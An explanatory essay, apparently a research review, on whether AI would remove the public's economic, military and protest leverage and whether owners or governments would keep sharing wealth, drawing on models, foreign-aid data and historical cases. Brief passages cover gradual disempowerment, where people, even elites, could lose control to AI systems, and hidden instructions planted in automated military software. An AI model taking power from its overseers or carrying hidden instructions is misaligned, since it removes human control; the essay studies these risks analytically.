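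Redistribution is therefore poor evidence that the public has gained power. When a ruler takes wealth from a few rich people and spreads it among millions, the rich lose their ability to resist the ruler, and the millions may be too scattered to resist in their place. A government that seized AI companies and paid everyone a dividend could end up with fewer rivals.

### What did the rulers need from the people they paid?

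Singapore's leaders relied the most on the people who received benefits, needing them as workers, conscripts and voters. Each role gave people some way to make the government pay attention. Germany's rulers also needed factory workers and conscripts, as well as parliament's approval for budgets. This doesn't prove that the rulers' needs made the benefits generous, since both countries were also getting richer.

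Roman emperors needed soldiers, but they needed the city's population mainly to stay quiet. In a story by Suetonius, included in MIT OpenCourseWare, an engineer offered the emperor Vespasian a cheap way to move heavy columns. Vespasian rewarded him but refused to use it, saying, "You must let me feed my poor commons." If the story is true, he chose to pay more to have the columns moved so that poor people could earn wages.

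Chinese officials likewise gain little from the labor of Dibao recipients, many of whom are old, ill or unemployed. The officials want these recipients not to protest. So people can receive payments for a long time without being economically useful, but it helps if they can cause unrest. Rome fed its own citizens for centuries while taking grain from farmers in Egypt, who were often poorer but lived too far away to riot in the capital.

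## Which sources of public leverage would AI remove?

Rulers who shared wealth usually needed something from the people they paid, such as work, taxes, military service or public order. AI could eventually supply most of these without the public's help, but it has not yet. Rich countries still get most of their tax revenue from what people earn and spend, and no government can control a large population without many police officers or soldiers. So far, AI has most clearly weakened the public's ability to protest, because facial recognition already helps Chinese officials prevent unrest.

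### Why might governments stop needing the public?

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, that governments and companies look after people for two reasons. People bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and they can threaten whoever is in charge by voting or rebelling. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. A technology company offers high pay and free meals because its engineers could work elsewhere. If AI did the work, governments and companies would get little back from spending on people, so Drago and Laine expect both to spend less. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that has left many people poor in countries rich in oil or minerals.

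*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that nobody has to plan. Governments have reason to serve people because of elections, but also because they rely on human taxpayers, soldiers and officials every day. AI could replace each of these for a sensible reason. It might process tax returns more cheaply than a clerk and without taking bribes, and a country that kept AI out of its army might fall behind its rivals. Politicians might come to rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and interpret existing ones. People would still vote, but their votes would have less and less influence over what the government does.

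In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) worries more about a small human elite. The paper describes a "tail risk", an unlikely but disastrous outcome. Suppose a rich family owns a car factory. At present it has to sell cars to pay for food, clothes and household staff. With good enough robots, the family could switch the factory to making robots that farm its land and clean its house. It would then need neither workers nor customers. Because the family would buy and sell very little, the government would have few wages or sales to tax.

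These writers disagree about who would end up in charge. Carvalho expects a human elite, and so do Drago and Laine, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think that even people at the top could lose control to AI systems. They expect elections to continue with less effect, whereas Carvalho thinks elites might dismantle democratic institutions altogether. Drago and Laine think a very well-governed democracy could escape the curse.

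*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection matters most for the extreme scenarios. If progress stopped before robots could do police work, for example, governments would still need human police officers, though people could lose other kinds of leverage.

### Would strikes still work?

A strike puts pressure on an employer because the employer loses money while the work isn't done. Suppose a company earns $1 million a day from the work of 1,000 people and can afford to lose $10 million. It can survive a strike by all of them for ten days. If AI can do 90% of their work, the strike costs only $100,000 a day, and the company can survive for 100 days.

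AI can already do a lot of office work. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that the systems available in early 2026 could complete software tasks that take an expert nearly five hours. Current systems can manage longer ones. A company can also run many copies of a system at once, so with enough computing power it could replace a whole department of strikers.

Robots are much further from replacing nurses, electricians and builders. Some of these workers may even gain leverage for a time, because AI companies need them to build data centres and power lines.

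But workers could lose leverage before AI can do their whole job. Carvalho gives the example of AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that performed about as well as the median participant in coding competitions. Its successor beat 85% of participants in 2023. Students who read about this might decide not to learn to code. Fewer good programmers would then enter the profession, and employers would find it easier to replace programmers.

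Workers' usefulness may also have helped them win political rights. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted, and gives the growing value of educated workers as one reason. Von Knebel admits that this explanation has a weakness, because schooling takes decades to pay off and any one factory owner would have received little of the benefit.

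### Who would pay the taxes?

In 2022, corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, according to Drago and Laine. Most of the rest came from people's pay and spending. Drago and Laine suggest watching for rich countries whose finances start to look like those of Norway, where oil provides about 30% of state revenue, or Saudi Arabia, where it provides 75%.

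Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

L / (1 + εL)

Here L is labour's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1 and labour receives half of all income, the maximum is about 33% of GDP. If labour's share falls to 10%, the maximum falls to about 9%, and the government has to find most of its money elsewhere.

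Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on AI use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes, and companies often charge by the token. Countries would collect the tax where people use AI, so even a country with no AI companies could raise money.

But a new tax would not necessarily restore the public's bargaining power. Suppose the government pays Ana $10,000 a year and she pays $1,000 of it back in taxes when she buys AI services. The government doesn't need her for that $1,000, because it could keep the money by paying her less. The companies that earn the money would have much more bargaining power than Ana.

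Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution can make people more dependent on the state. A worker who loses a job to AI and receives a government payment has less economic power over the government, while the government has more power over the worker. Sharing wealth can therefore replace lost income but make the loss of leverage worse.

### Would a ruler still need willing police and soldiers?

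Kulveit and colleagues point out that the ability of police officers and soldiers to disobey restrains governments in two ways. If a government badly mistreats the people from whom it recruits its forces, those forces may overthrow it or let someone else do so. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders, such as an order to shoot at a crowd.

Suppose a ruler needs 10,000 armed men to control a capital city. The ruler has to recruit widely, and many of the men will have friends and relatives in any crowd of protesters. If drones and software allowed 500 men to do the same job, the ruler could choose the most loyal and pay them very well. The ruler's winning coalition would shrink, and the ruler would have less reason to provide anything for everyone else.

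Fully automating the army and police would remove more of the public's leverage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a dictator whose military and police drones and robots follow every order and could put down any uprising. But such a force would also create new ways to remove the dictator. An insider could hide instructions in its software, or a foreign government could take it over in a cyberattack. The engineers who maintained the system might therefore gain some of the leverage that soldiers had lost.

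Weapons have previously changed who holds power. *The Intelligence Curse* gives the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could fight with it. Iron was easier to get, so rulers could arm many foot soldiers. Power became less centralised and economic inequality fell. An army of expensive drones could reverse this change, although cheap drones used by rebels might not.

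Von Knebel thinks that mass armies did more to spread democracy than fear of revolt, because many countries extended the vote around the time of major wars. Countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic, which is one reason to doubt the importance of revolt. Libyans had about 15 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but rebels still needed NATO's air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. The evidence on guns probably understates the importance of unrest, because protesters without guns can stop factories, block streets and persuade soldiers to change sides. The studies of nineteenth-century Europe also suggest that fear of revolution had some effect. But if von Knebel is even partly right, people could lose a lot of leverage simply because armies no longer needed them.

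Armies already use AI to guide drones and analyse intelligence, but no country is known to have an army or police force that could control its population without the cooperation of many people.

### Can people still organise a protest?

Large crowds used to give protesters some protection. If 100,000 people protest and the police can arrest 1,000 of them, each protester has a 1% chance of arrest. If cameras can identify most of the crowd, the police can arrest people at home over the following months, or the government can take away their jobs and benefits. People who expect this may stay away, which makes the protest smaller and more dangerous for those who still go.

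Before AI, governments needed many informers and officers to watch people closely. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that AI has greatly reduced the cost and labour of surveillance, and links AI surveillance to self-censorship and less political activity.

The best evidence that facial recognition reduces protest comes from China. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) compared records of government contracts for the technology with reports of local unrest, and found that local governments bought more of it after unrest. Governments might also buy it where they expect unrest, which would make its effects hard to measure. The researchers therefore used changes in the weather, which affect whether people protest. Weather that usually increased protests increased them less in places that had already bought more facial recognition. Carvalho also cites the same team's finding that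 China exports this technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

The study covers an older generation of AI. Cameras could recognise a face, but police still had to decide whom to visit and make the arrest. Newer systems can also read messages and summarise what thousands of people are planning, so they could further reduce the work police have to do.

Fewer protests may also mean fewer concessions. In the earlier experiment by Chen, Pan and Xu, Chinese county governments were more likely to answer requests for help that mentioned collective action. If officials can prevent collective action, they have less reason to answer. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest, so their results do not show whether officials have made fewer concessions.

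### Could AI change what people ask for?

A government might not need to stop people from voting or protesting if it could change what they wanted. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs a majority for its policies and can pay to change public opinion, but does not know which policy it will want next year.

Suppose 80% of people support a policy and the elite decides to drop it. The elite must change the minds of 30% of the population before it has a majority. If opinion is evenly split, it needs to persuade almost nobody. In Kunievsky's model, a single elite therefore either leaves opinion alone or moves it closer to an even split. He calls this polarisation, though it does not imply that the two sides hate each other. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the public becomes evenly divided sooner, and elections limit the elite less.

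Competition can reverse this. If two opposing elites take turns in power, an evenly split public is as useful to the next government as to the current one. Each side may therefore prefer to build a larger majority, perhaps 65%, that is too expensive for its rival to overturn. Cheaper persuasion can then make the public more united. This is one reason to expect AI to do more damage in a country with one dominant party than in one where parties regularly replace each other.

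The model assumes that money can buy changes in opinion and does not test how well AI changes people's minds. Kunievsky cites several recent experiments on persuasion by language models. But someone who changes an answer in an experiment may change it back before an election, especially if opponents use the same tools.

Carvalho suggests that AI could also distract people from politics by giving them personalised films, games and companions that they prefer to the world outside. American teenagers already spend about 4.8 hours a day on social media. But social media has also helped people to organise protests, so the time teenagers spend on it is weak evidence that they have become easier to govern.

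### Would an elite still offer money or votes?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier model, an elite gives people money or the vote to prevent a revolt. If a revolt cannot succeed, the elite has no need to give them either, even if they are poorer and angrier than before.

AI could also lead the elite to choose repression over granting the vote while revolt remained possible. In the earlier example, where revolt threatens in one year out of ten, the elite prefers repression if each episode costs less than about $52,600 per poor person. If AI cut that cost from $80,000 to $40,000, the elite would repress the poor instead of offering them the vote, even though the poor were just as ready to revolt.

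*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) extends this kind of model to automation. Workers who join a revolt risk losing their wages. As automation shifts a larger share of income from workers to owners, workers have less to lose from a revolt and more to gain. A government that serves the owners can respond by limiting automation, paying for public services or using repression. The services have to become more generous as automation increases, whereas repression costs a fixed share of output. More automation therefore makes repression more attractive to the owners.

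Suppose an almost fully automated economy produces $100. In the model, owners who chose not to use force would do best to spend about half of it on public services, which would leave them about $50 if no revolt succeeded. If repression cost $30 and left a 5% chance of a successful revolt, they could expect to keep 95% of $70, or $66.50. They would therefore choose repression even if public services could remove all risk of revolt.

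If repression cost $60, they could expect to keep only $38. Public services would be better for them if the services gave the government at least a 76% chance of surviving. Cheaper surveillance and automated police could therefore lead a government to switch from sharing to repression. The model leaves out AI's effect on the cost of repression, but Acemoglu and colleagues note that it would strengthen their conclusion.

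The owners might also want to overthrow a democracy. In a highly automated economy where repression cost 30% of output and left the same 5% risk, they would gain from a coup once voters could tax them at more than 33.5%. If repression cost 60%, that threshold would rise to 62%. Generous wealth-sharing could therefore endanger a democracy if it did nothing to make a coup harder.

The model understates how hard a coup would be. It assumes that owners can act together and will probably succeed if they do. Real owners compete with one another, and many would fear what a new dictator might do to them. Governments have also responded to automation in different ways. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that Mexico repressed miners who feared losing their jobs, while American authorities found new ways to compensate miners in response to coal strikes in 1902 and 1943.

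### Is AI like oil?

AI resembles oil in that it takes a lot of capital to produce, a few organisations control much of it, and it could bring in a lot of money with few workers. Drago and Laine think AI would weaken the public more than oil did. Oil money pays for soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace. Oil also runs out, which gives a government some reason to educate people for other industries.

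Irwin and colleagues also compare AI to oil. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty" because governments with oil have no reason to look after them. They give no poverty figures, and the claim is almost certainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens have received state jobs and benefits, and child deaths in Oman have fallen steeply, as Drago and Laine mention. Some citizens of both countries are poor, and many migrant workers there are much poorer, but the claim is about most citizens. It is closer to the truth for Venezuela, whose economy collapsed in the 2010s.

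Oil-rich governments can treat people well even when they don't need their taxes, but Oman's ruler began to do so while fighting a rebellion. Drago and Laine doubt that this would happen in a country with advanced AI, because the government could find rebels early and defeat them with drones. They also expect that a ruler who made concessions could later take them back. This is a reasonable worry, but Oman kept expanding services for decades after the war ended, so governments do not always stop sharing as soon as a threat has passed.

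Oil revenue usually goes straight to the government, while AI revenue goes first to private companies, so the government has to tax them or own their shares to collect any of it. Carvalho thinks the companies could demand a say in public spending in return for their taxes. The public would then have to worry about both the companies and the government, but neither would control all the money.

Drago and Laine use Norway to show that good government can overcome the resource curse, and contrast it with the Democratic Republic of Congo. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* reasonably objects that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much. The earlier study of 12 countries that gained oil is better evidence, and it also found that strong democracies usually remained democratic. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers and soldiers after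 it found oil, so its experience does not show what would happen if a democracy stopped needing them.

### What could the public still withhold?

AI companies depend on many things they do not control, including chips. Carvalho reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 92% of the world's most advanced processors and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a blockade or invasion of Taiwan could end the West's advantage in AI. This dependence gives leverage to a few governments and companies, and perhaps to their engineers, but very little to someone like Ana.

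Data centres give ordinary people a new form of leverage because they need land, water, electricity and usually planning permission. Residents in many places have objected to the noise and to the effect on their bills. A town that can block a data centre can also ask for something in return for approving it, such as cheaper electricity or a yearly payment. This leverage is strongest before construction, and a company can build elsewhere. Carvalho mentions data centres in Iceland and one that Microsoft placed under the sea off Orkney. Towns would get better terms if they negotiated together or if national law required companies to share the benefits.

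Companies also need customers, at least for now, and competition can give those customers a large share of the gains. Suppose an AI service is worth $100 to a user and costs $10 to provide. A monopoly might charge $90, leaving the user a gain of $10. If several companies offer something similar, the price might fall to $15 and the user's gain would be $85. Carvalho thought DeepSeek-R1, a cheap Chinese model released in January 2025, made this kind of competition more likely. But profits might move to the companies that build popular products on top of the models. Lower prices also don't help people who have lost their income and can't pay.

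Citizens can also use AI to defend themselves. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* recommends making AI available to everyone so that a few people do not control it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could follow complicated decisions and argue for a person's interests. An assistant that reads every planning application or tax proposal could be very useful to a small campaign group, but less so if the group had to get it from a company or government it opposed. Carvalho points out that a provider could secretly give people a worse version, which they would find hard to prove.

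Established democracies also still have elections. Arbel and colleagues answer the fear of gradual disempowerment partly by pointing out that people will keep the vote and can use it to regulate AI. AI companies rely on governments to enforce their contracts and protect their property, and they can't easily ignore a government that can cut off their electricity or close their offices. Voters can therefore put pressure on these companies even if the companies no longer need workers.

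Elections need support from other institutions. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* describes a "protective belt" of civil society, the rule of law and organised political parties, but adds that these depend on how power is distributed. A trade union whose members have lost their jobs, for example, will have less money for campaigns. Von Knebel cites research that counted 42 countries becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a finding that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once this begins. AI did not cause these declines, but they show that the vote can weaken even while people are still needed.

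Voters may also use their power for something other than larger payments. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. People who expected AI to harm their industry tended to be more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the system was "rigged", especially if they valued their jobs for purpose, community or status. The survey cannot show that fear of AI caused these views. But Jacobs also reviews earlier research in which workers exposed to automation often turned to right-wing populist parties, many of which did not support more generous welfare.

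## What reasons to share would remain?

People who own AI might keep paying everyone else even if they no longer needed other people's work, taxes or military service. Companies want customers, and in a much richer economy a good income for everyone could cost the owners a small part of their wealth. Rich countries also support millions of people who don't work. But owners as a group lose money when they pay people to buy their products, and rich countries spend only about 0.26% of their income on foreign aid, which goes to people who can't vote in the donor countries' elections.

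### Would companies pay people to be their customers?

A common argument is that companies can't let the public become poor, because nobody would be left to buy what they make. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) examines this argument with a model in which company owners control the government. Each owner has a modern method for making one good. Before AI, this method requires skilled workers, who earn enough to buy more than the basics. AI then replaces them, and every worker earns the same basic wage.

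In the model, everyone buys one unit of each good in the same order, starting with necessities such as food, until their money runs out. A unit costs c to make by an old method that anyone can use, and k by the modern method. Owners charge c and keep c − k per unit as profit, because someone using the old method would undercut any higher price. The government taxes these profits at rate t and shares the money equally as a UBI.

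Someone who earns l from work and receives z from the government can buy goods up to number (l + z)/c. Companies make a profit of c − k on each sale, and z is the taxed part of that profit. Combining these gives the range of goods that people can afford:

l / (c(1 − t) + kt)

Suppose that l is 1, c is 1 and k is 0.2. Goods are numbered on a continuous scale, and without a tax, good 1 is the last one people can afford on their wages.

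The maker of good 2 has no customers unless people's incomes double. A profit tax of 62.5% would double them by funding a UBI of 1 on top of the wage of 1. The maker of good 2 prefers this rate because nobody could afford the good at a lower rate, and a higher rate would only take more of its profit. The maker of good 1 already sells to everyone, so it prefers a tax of zero.

| Profit tax | UBI per person | Goods people can afford | After-tax profit per sale | All owners' profit per person |
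|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Up to 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.47 | Up to 1.47 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 62.5% | 1 | Up to 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 4 | Up to 5 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the public gets a UBI therefore depends on which owners have the most influence. If the maker of good 2 decided, the public would get a UBI, provided the government could collect enough tax. If the government could collect no more than 40%, nobody could afford good 2. Its maker might then prefer to block AI, so that skilled workers kept their jobs and could keep buying good 2.

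In another version of the model, owners offer money to a politician, who chooses the policy that brings in the most. A 62.5% tax would cost each maker of necessities (goods up to number 1) 0.5 per customer, so each would pay up to that much to stop it. The makers of goods between 1 and 2 would pay at most 0.3 to get it. The makers of necessities outbid them, and the tax ends up at zero.

Company owners as a group would lose money if they were taxed to fund a UBI, even though people would spend the UBI on their products. If production costs are 20% of the price, each dollar of UBI costs the owners a dollar in tax and returns 80 cents in profit. An investor with shares in every company would therefore oppose the tax, although some of those companies would gain from it. If AI cut production costs to 1% of the price, the owners would lose only one cent per dollar, but they would still have no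 profit motive to fund the UBI.

Public pressure for redistribution could also change which producers support AI. Saint-Paul finds that if the makers of necessities expected voters to impose a high tax once AI arrived, they would lobby against it instead. The makers of more expensive goods would then welcome it.

### What if people had no wages at all?

AI replaces skilled staff in this model, but companies still need ordinary workers to make the goods. If wages almost disappeared, with l falling to 0.01, then under the formula people could afford goods only up to 0.05, even if the government took all the profit. Companies earn that profit by selling to people with wages, so there would be hardly anything to tax.

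Saint-Paul did not design the model for this case, and it is not a forecast. Machines that made human work worthless would also make goods much cheaper to produce. If k fell to 0.002 along with wages, a tax could make good 2 affordable again, but the rate would have to be 99.7%.

The model also leaves out what the owners buy for themselves, because there are too few of them to support mass production. With advanced robots, they might not need mass production. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 people who own all the robots and trade only with one another, a larger version of Carvalho's family with a car factory.

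Companies today depend on the public's spending, so a sudden fall in wages would hurt many of them at once. Their owners might support payments to the public for some years, while their factories and brands were still set up to serve ordinary households. The owners would have less reason to do so as they found other uses for their machines.

### How cheap could generosity become?

Paying $50,000 a year to each of the 342 million people in the United States would cost $17.1 trillion. Figures in the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) imply that the country will produce about $32 trillion in 2026. The payments would therefore take about 53% of output, roughly three times federal revenue.

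If output grew tenfold while prices and the population stayed the same, the payments would take 5.3% of GDP and give a family of four $200,000 a year. Social Security, the US public pension system, already takes 5.2%.

An economy would take about 116 years to grow tenfold at 2% a year, 24 years at 10%, or 9 years at 30%. No large economy has ever kept up 30% growth, though some economists take seriously the possibility that AI could greatly speed up growth.

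The low cost of sharing is a good reason for optimism, because even a weak motive could be enough. Owners who would never give up half of their income to avoid unrest, or to feel like decent people, might give up a twentieth. But they would still need some motive. If they were willing to give only 1% of output, the economy would have to grow about 53-fold before everyone got $50,000.

The payment is also cheap only if it grows more slowly than the economy. After tenfold growth, output would be about $935,000 per person, so someone with $50,000 would have about a twentieth of the average. People might reasonably ask for more, especially if land or medical care had become expensive. If the payment grew as fast as output, it would still cost 53% of output.

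Owners may not feel they have money to spare, either. Someone with enough houses may still want to outbid a rival for land, computing power or political influence, and could spend any amount of money doing so. A government in an arms race could likewise decide that it needed the last 5% of output for weapons.

Even owners who want nobody to be poor might each wait for the others to pay. If one owner gave away $1 billion a year, each American would receive about $3.

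Rich countries already show that being able to pay for sharing doesn't guarantee it. According to GovAI's report on benefit sharing, nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. Giving each of them $2 a day would cost about $511 billion a year, before delivery costs. That is about 0.8% of the combined income of the main donor countries, which gave 0.26% of their income in foreign aid in 2025. War and corruption would make it hard to reach some of these people, but many live in places where charities and governments already send cash.

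### Would the wealthy make each other pay?

Taxes solve the problem of owners waiting for one another to contribute, because everyone has to. Trammell and Ho point out that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to people whose work has little market value, including many who are old, disabled or destitute. They see no law of nature that would stop these transfers from continuing indefinitely. If one rich person cheats on their taxes, the others in effect organise against the cheat, since their taxes pay for the courts and investigators.

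In principle, the wealthy could keep one another giving to the public without a government, which Trammell and Ho call a "philanthropic equilibrium". Suppose that 100 robot owners each gain $20 million a year from doing business with one another. By custom, each also gives $5 million a year to the public, and the others refuse to deal with anyone who stops. An owner who stopped giving would save $5 million a year and lose $20 million, so they all keep giving.

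However, the owners could agree on a different custom. If they all stopped giving but kept trading, each would gain $5 million a year. The public would lose $500 million, but it takes no part in the trade and has nothing to threaten the owners with. Trammell and Ho recognise that the arrangement could end if the wealthy renegotiated it or if some shock disrupted their relationships.

Taxes are harder to renegotiate in a democracy, because the people who receive the money also help to choose the government. Pensioners, for example, can't go on strike, but they vote, and in the United States they do so at higher rates than young adults. Their children often support pensions too, partly to avoid looking after their parents themselves. Workers expect to grow old, and many feel their contributions have earned them a pension.

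Pensions show that people can receive a lot of money for decades without working, so people could lose the power to strike without losing their income. But pensions are weak evidence that the wealthy would pay people who had no vote. Robot owners also have less reason than workers to expect to need the payments later.

Some people get support without being able to vote. Children do, although their parents can vote for schools. In almost every American state, people in prison for serious crimes cannot vote, yet courts have ruled that prisons must give them food, shelter and medical care, which they receive, though often of poor quality. Norms and laws can therefore protect unpopular people with little power, but perhaps only at a very basic level.

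One reply to *The benevolence of the butcher* argues that a state strong enough to protect the owners' property can also tax them, by force if necessary. The post's author answers that institutions might survive for a while out of habit, but people would gradually discover what they could get away with.

The reply is right that a tax doesn't rely on the owners' kindness. But a government could protect the owners' property and pay the public nothing, as many have. Whether a government uses its power to help Ana depends on who controls it.

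### What might one country offer another?

Most people live in countries that don't have a leading AI company, so domestic taxes on AI profits might bring them little. They might still benefit if a leading country wanted something from their government. GovAI suggests that a leading country could share AI's benefits in return for help with safety standards, security or trade rules. For example, it might offer cheap access to its models to countries that test their own AI systems and keep stolen technology off their territory.

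A leading country could pay a smaller one to close its AI project, and both could gain. Suppose the smaller country expects the project to earn it $20 billion a year. The project might also cause an accident abroad, and the leading country puts the expected damage to itself at $100 billion a year. Any yearly payment between $20 billion and $100 billion would leave both better off.

North Korea made a deal of this kind in 1994. It agreed to freeze the reactors it could use to make plutonium for weapons. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year, and an international group was to build two reactors less suited to making weapons. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The group never finished the new reactors, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The freeze lasted about eight years, so the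 bargain achieved something, but each side had reason to doubt that the other would keep its word.

Deals like this reward governments that can cause or prevent a problem. A country that makes parts for chip factories, has its own advanced AI project, or could shelter a reckless developer can ask for a lot. Malawi, which has none of this leverage, can ask for much less, even though its people are poorer. The money also goes first to the government, and North Koreans had no vote on how their government used the fuel it received.

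The leading country would have to be careful about what it shared. GovAI warns that wider access to AI could spread dangerous capabilities or make competition less safe. A leading country could also use its gifts to pressure others. If Ana's government ran its hospitals and tax office on a foreign AI system, it would struggle to refuse a demand from the country that could switch the system off.

Sharing may sometimes be unnecessary, because companies want foreign customers and already offer chatbots in most countries. But selling someone access to a chatbot doesn't replace their wages, and people without reliable electricity or internet can't use one.

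### How much do rich countries give people who can't vote for them?

Foreign aid is a useful guide to how people with money treat those who have no vote in their decisions. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), aid from the main donors fell from 0.34% of their combined national income in 2024 to 0.26% in 2025, when it totalled $174.3 billion. Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1%, the largest yearly fall on record, even though the donors' economies grew by 1.7%.

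The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for about three-quarters of the fall. Its remaining aid of $29 billion was about 0.1% of its GDP. By contrast, CBO expects Social Security spending to rise from $1,575 billion in 2025 to $1,666 billion in 2026. One difference between the two programmes is that pension spending rises automatically with prices and the number of retired people, while Congress has to approve most aid spending each year. But pensioners could also vote against politicians who cut their pensions, while almost nobody who lost aid could do so.

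Poor countries can do little when donors change their minds. Malawi gets about 60% of its health spending from abroad, and the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) expects its health aid to fall by about half between 2024 and 2026. Total aid could drop to 0.21% of donors' income by 2028. The projections assume that donors make their planned cuts, which the OECD calls "policy choices". If donors kept giving the same share of their income as in 2025, aid would grow.

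Some of the recent fall in aid came from the end of unusual spending on vaccines, refugees and Ukraine. But Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters* reports that cuts to donors' core aid budgets were the largest part of the 2025 fall. It forecasts that by 2028 aid will be about 40% below its 2023 peak.

Aid also suggests that strategic value matters more than need. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, including money from European Union institutions. All the least developed countries together, home to more than a billion people, received $28.1 billion. Ukraine had been invaded and badly needed help, and $20.4 billion of its money came as loans under a G7-led scheme, but European governments were also concerned about their own security.

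Norms can keep people giving for a long time, though usually not very much. Rich countries have given aid for more than 60 years to people who could not vote in their elections, and the amount rose by almost a third between 2019 and 2023. Norway gave 1.03% of its national income in 2025, and Denmark, Luxembourg and Sweden also gave more than the United Nations target of 0.7%.

This table shows what each US resident would get if Americans shared the same percentages of their national output equally among themselves:

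| Share of output | Per person in 2026 | Per person after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26%, average foreign aid | $240 | $2,400 |
| 0.7%, the UN aid target | $650 | $6,500 |
| 1.03%, Norway's aid | $960 | $9,600 |
| 5.2%, US Social Security | $4,900 | $49,000 |

Even in an economy ten times larger, Ana would get only about a quarter of her $10,000 if money were shared at the average rate for foreign aid. She would get nearly all of it at Norway's rate.

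Owners might well give more to people in their own country than to strangers abroad. They would share a language, schools and perhaps relatives with the people near them, and would see poverty at home every day. But aid totals overstate how much donors give to people in poor countries out of kindness. Some aid buys influence, and donors spent 13% of the 2025 total on refugees within their own borders.

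## Could payments be made hard to take back?

A government can make payments much harder to cancel by guaranteeing them in a constitution, giving people their own shares, or letting them control some of the computers that run AI. Each method takes some power away from whoever pays. That power doesn't always have to go to the recipients, because courts and foreign governments have sometimes made a state pay people who could not vote there.

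The safety of a payment depends on who can stop it, what stopping it would cost them, and what the recipients could do in response. Ana's board can stop her dividend at any meeting, it would save money by doing so, and she could only complain. Other arrangements would protect her better:

| Design | Who could stop the payment | What it would cost them | What recipients could do |
|---|---|---|---|
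| Cash under an ordinary law | A majority of legislators | Votes, if elections are fair | Vote or protest |
| Cash under a constitutional guarantee | A larger majority, or a ruler who ignores the courts | A long campaign, or an open breach of the law | Sue |
| A trust that owns shares for the public | The trustees, the company's board, or a government that seizes the shares | Lawsuits and worried investors | Sue |
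| Non-voting shares that people own | The company's board | Usually the directors' own dividends too | Sue, or sell if the rules allow it |
| Voting shares that people own | The company's board | The same, and perhaps their seats | Replace the board, with enough votes |
| A personal share of computing power | Whoever can bypass the locks | Lost computing power, if the locks hold | Refuse to switch it on |
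| Machines with off switches | Whoever can disable the switches | Lost production | Switch machines off |

### What can a constitution or a trust protect?

Since 1970, the Illinois constitution has protected public employees' pensions from cuts. By 2013 the state had saved far less than it owed, so legislators passed a law reducing future pension increases. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously struck it down in 2015. The judges did not accept that a financial emergency justified the cut, so the state still had to pay the promised increases.

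Alaskans have no legal right to a dividend of a set size, because the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that legislators decide the amount each year. A guarantee for AI payments would therefore need to promise each person a specific sum or formula, require the treasury to pay it without a yearly vote, and let people sue if it doesn't. A formula such as 5% of GDP, split equally, would also protect the payments from inflation, which reduced the value of Iran's fixed payment.

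The Illinois judges could rely on officials to obey them. In Kuwait, by contrast, the emir suspended parts of the constitution in 2024 and has ruled by decree since. A constitutional guarantee means that a ruler who wants to stop paying has to break the law openly instead of quietly changing a budget, and that will deter some rulers much more than others.

A company could also give shares permanently to an independent trust that has to pay every resident equally. The company could not take these shares back, though it might be able to if they were held by a fund it wholly owned. But if the trust's shares had no votes, the board could stop the income by paying no dividends. It could also move the profitable part of the business into another company, and the trust would have to prove in court that this was unlawful.

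Trammell and Ho mention ownership structures in which minority shareholders can veto certain changes to company policy. A trust might be able to veto new share issues, major asset sales and changes to the dividend policy, but have no say in which AI models the company builds. This would give it power over the payment but very little else in the firm.

### What happened when every Russian got a voucher?

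If people owned shares themselves, a government that wanted to stop the payments would have to tax the shares heavily or seize them from millions of owners, rather than just leave the payments out of a budget. Russia tried a similar form of individual share ownership between 1992 and 1994, when it offered every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies.

In *Privatizing Russia* (1993), Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny describe the voucher programme they helped to design. Each voucher cost 25 rubles, or about five US cents, at a savings bank and had a face value of 10,000 rubles. By the end of January 1993, people had collected almost 97% of the vouchers. They could sell a voucher for cash, give it to an investment fund, or use it to bid for shares in a company. If a company offered a million shares and received 500,000 vouchers, for example, each voucher bought two shares.

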